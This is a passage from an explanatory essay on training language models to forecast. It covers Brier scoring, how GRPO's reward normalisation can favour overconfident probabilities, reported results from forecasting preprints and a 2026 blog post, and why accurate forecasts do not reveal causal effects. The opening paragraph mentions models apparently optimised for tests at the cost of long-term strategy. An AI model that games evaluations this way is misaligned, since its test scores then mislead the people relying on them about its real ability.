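Back Bay Battery offers a little indirect evidence. Allen and McDonald note that the later models did better on tests in other fields but worse at balancing present profit against future growth. They suggest that developers may have optimised the models for those tests at the expense of forward-looking strategy. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of any training method, but it is a reason not to assume that success on short tasks will carry over to long-term strategy.

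### Training on questions with known answers

Developers can use real outcomes without waiting for them by training a model to forecast questions that have already been settled, such as whether a company released a product by May. They give the model only information from before the answer was known. The model outputs a probability, and the outcome determines its reward.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 90% scores 0.25. Over many questions, reporting honest probabilities therefore earns the best reward.

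GRPO, a training method that compares several attempts at the same task, can undo this because it divides each advantage by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose one attempt at that question answers 70%, another answers 90%, and the event happens 70% of the time. After the division, the attempt that scores better gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, however large the difference. The 90% answer scores better whenever the event happens, so training favours it even though it is overconfident. Without the division, its larger losses when the event doesn't happen outweigh its smaller, more frequent gains, and training favours the 70% answer. Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec identified this problem in a 2025 preprint and corrected it by removing the division.

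Other preprints report that the general method works. In 2025, Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on news headlines and questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They report in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* that it matched or exceeded the accuracy of OpenAI's larger o1 model and gave better-calibrated probabilities. Nikhil Chandak and colleagues generated questions automatically from news articles and used an archive of old news to keep later information out. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that their 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial ones.

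The blog post *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster* (2026) describes a model that first worked from a prepared summary for each question. Progress stopped at a level that depended on how much information the summary contained. The model then researched each question itself, using old versions of Wikipedia pages, archived websites and past financial data. This setup is in effect a simulator of the internet as it was on an earlier date, with real outcomes.

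The developer reports that DeepSeek V3.1, an open model trained this way, improved steadily on 100 questions from a forecasting competition and did much better than large commercial models. The developer also reports that an earlier version won a few hundred dollars in live competitions in March 2026, but acknowledges that the best forecasting systems, which combine several models and more elaborate research, were still better. If scores on single questions typically vary by about 0.25, the average over 100 questions has a standard error of about 0.025, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

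Even where real outcomes exist, they mostly cover short periods. A model may have already read the answer to an older question, so training on it could reward recall rather than prediction. Developers therefore prefer questions that were settled after the model's original training data ends, which usually means predicting months ahead, not decades.

### Predicting an outcome and causing it

A strategist also needs to know what its own actions would change, and accurate forecasts don't necessarily reveal this. Suppose 100 companies are in trouble and 100 are healthy. Cutting prices raises a company's chance of survival by 10 percentage points in either group, but companies in trouble cut prices more often:

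| Company | Cuts prices | Survive after cutting | Keeps prices | Survive without cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In trouble | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Healthy | 20 | 19 (95%) | 80 | 68 (85%) |
| All | 100 | 59 (59%) | 100 | 76 (76%) |

A forecaster that can't tell which companies are in trouble will correctly predict that 59% of those that cut prices will survive, compared with 76% of the others. A manager who relied on these forecasts would keep prices up, even though cutting them would help. Better research can solve this problem only if it reveals which companies are in trouble.

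The forecasting developer also trained the model on personal questions of the form "If I do X, will I regret it?" These are closer to planning, but a person who takes one option never sees the result of the other. Records also contain few examples of truly new strategies, or of how rivals would respond to them. A company can get some of the missing evidence from experiments, for example by choosing at random which towns get a lower price, but mergers and wars can't be randomised.
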